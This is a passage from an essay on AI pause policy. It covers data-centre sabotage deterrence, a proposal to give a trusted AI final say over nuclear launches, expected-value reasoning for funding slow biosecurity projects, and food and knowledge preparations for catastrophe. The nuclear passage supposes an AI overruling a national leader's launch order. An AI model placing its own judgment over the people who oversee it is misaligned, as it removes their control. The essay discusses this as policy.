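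Like MAIM's sabotage threats, the arrangement would depend on governments judging correctly when a rival's project had become dangerous. Losing data centres would do far less harm than a nuclear war, so the arrangement may still be safer than bombing secret projects. But by then much of each country's economy would depend on its data centres, and a government that lost them might retaliate with other weapons.

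Around 2040, once researchers were very confident that AI was aligned, governments would give it the final say over nuclear launches. Alexander imagines it refusing a leader who tried to launch for no reason during a coup. Giving AI this power could prevent some of the worst accidents, but not during the decade of waiting. It could also weaken deterrence, because an enemy might be more willing to attack if it thought the AI would block retaliation. If the AI would permit retaliation, it would need to judge correctly whether an attack was real.

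### Paying for projects that take years

Funders have to decide whether to start projects that advanced AI might soon make unnecessary. Suppose a biosecurity project costs $25 million and, after eight years, prevents $100 million worth of harm. Suppose also that the project is worth nothing if transformative AI arrives first, because AI has either solved the problem or caused a catastrophe. If q is the chance that transformative AI takes more than eight years to arrive, the project's expected benefit is q × $100 million.

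The table compares paying the full cost at once with paying in two stages. In the staged version, funders spend $5 million in the first two years and the other $20 million only if a long delay looks certain by then. The last column shows a different project, with a benefit of $100 million. Half of that benefit comes within two years, before AI would arrive even without a delay, and the other half comes only if there is a delay.

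| Chance of a long delay | Expected benefit of the eight-year project | Net value, paid at once | Net value, paid in stages | Expected benefit of the early project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | −$15 million | $3 million | $55 million |
| 30% | $30 million | $5 million | $19 million | $65 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $35 million | $43 million | $80 million |

A campaigner who raises the chance of a delay from 10% to 30% triples the slow project's expected benefit and turns it from a bad investment into a good one. Each extra percentage point adds $1 million to the project's expected benefit, or $100 million across a hundred such projects. The early project gains only half as much per point, because half its benefit does not depend on the delay. Raising the chance from 10% to 60% would multiply the slow project's expected benefit by six but increase the early project's by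 only about 45%.

The project is worth more if there is a pause because people would be exposed to the danger for longer, so its higher value is not an additional benefit of the pause. Suppose a pause would lead to $1 billion of pandemic harm and the project would prevent a tenth of it. Raising the chance of a pause by ten percentage points then adds $100 million of expected harm without the project and $90 million with it. Campaigners for a pause should want someone to fund the project because it reduces the expected harm from a pause.

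Paying for slow projects in stages largely addresses the worry that they will be wasted if no pause comes. With a 10% chance of delay, it turns an expected loss of $15 million into a small gain. In practice, funders will rarely know after two years whether a delay will last, and some projects cannot stop and restart without losing their staff. Funders can still start with designs, trials and permits, and order expensive equipment later.

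The right row depends on the kind of pause as well as its chance of success. Plan A gives an agreement like the one it proposes a 5–20% chance, and transformative AI would still arrive within about eight years under that agreement. A campaigner for MIRI's halt would therefore have more reason to support slow biosecurity projects than a campaigner for Plan A who was equally likely to succeed. Someone who expects AI to change society slowly, with or without a pause, could reasonably use the 60% row.

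AI may remain the largest risk even after a pause begins. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a secret project overtaking the agreement, or coming close enough to force a response, at around 20%. A background risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years. On those estimates, a 15% cut in background risk would do as much good as a 1% cut in the risk of catastrophe under Plan A. Campaigners who accept these figures should spend most of their money on inspections and alignment. They might still fund some pandemic defences, because compulsory screening and respirators could plausibly achieve a large cut at a known cost, while nobody knows how much another million dollars would reduce the risk from AI. Anyone who thinks AI is much less dangerous should divide the money more evenly.

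### Preparing for a delay caused by catastrophe

People would have to prepare in advance for a stall in AI development that begins with a nuclear war or a devastating pandemic, and many of the preparations would be useful whatever happens with AI. According to Mowshowitz, Buterin includes pandemic resistance and secure supplies of food and other basic resources among the defences worth building whether AI progress is fast or slow.

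Food is the most urgent need. The world's grain stocks equal about 30% of a year's use. If farmers stopped feeding grain to animals and factories stopped turning it into fuel, the stocks could feed people for about eight months. A large nuclear war could cause poor harvests for years, which is longer than the stocks would last. In addition to seaweed farming, researchers including Denkenberger have proposed converting paper mills to make sugar from wood fibre and producing protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. Governments could test these methods now, build a few pilot plants and decide which factories to convert first.

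Some of those methods need electricity and working factories. A plan for a worse collapse would rely more on potatoes and other crops that tolerate cold, with seed stored close to where farmers would plant it. The Svalbard seed vault in the Norwegian Arctic stores more than a million seed samples to preserve crop varieties, but it could not supply enough seed to plant the world's fields.

Governments also need to agree on how to keep food trade open. In 2007 and 2008, several countries restricted rice exports to protect their own people, and the world price roughly tripled within months, although there was no worldwide crop failure. After a nuclear war, similar restrictions could cause famine in countries that depend on imports, even if there were enough food elsewhere.

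Such planning may be worth the money even if the danger is small. If the chance of a war that would starve five billion people is 1 in 5,000 a year, and preparation would save a tenth of them, then preparation would save 100,000 lives a year in expectation. If the scientists who doubt the worst soot estimates are right and the true chance is ten times lower, it would still save 10,000. Unlike the eight-year project, a food plan offers some protection as soon as officials know how to use it, so its value depends less on when advanced AI arrives.

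Preserving knowledge is harder than storing documents. In the 2000s, the United States found that it could no longer easily make Fogbank, a material used in some of its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the people who knew the process had left. An archive for survivors would need practical instructions for making fertiliser, antibiotics, machine tools and electrical equipment, preferably tested by people with no experience of the work. It should also be readable without a computer. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of public code on film in an Arctic mine. The film should last for centuries, but most of the code would be of little use to survivors without working computers.

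An archive would also affect what happened when AI development resumed. Records of alignment research and past AI accidents could save later researchers from starting over. But instructions for training powerful models would help them build dangerous AI again sooner, and details of engineered pathogens could endanger an already weak population. The archive's curators could leave out the pathogen details and store the safety research in several places, in print and in more than one language.
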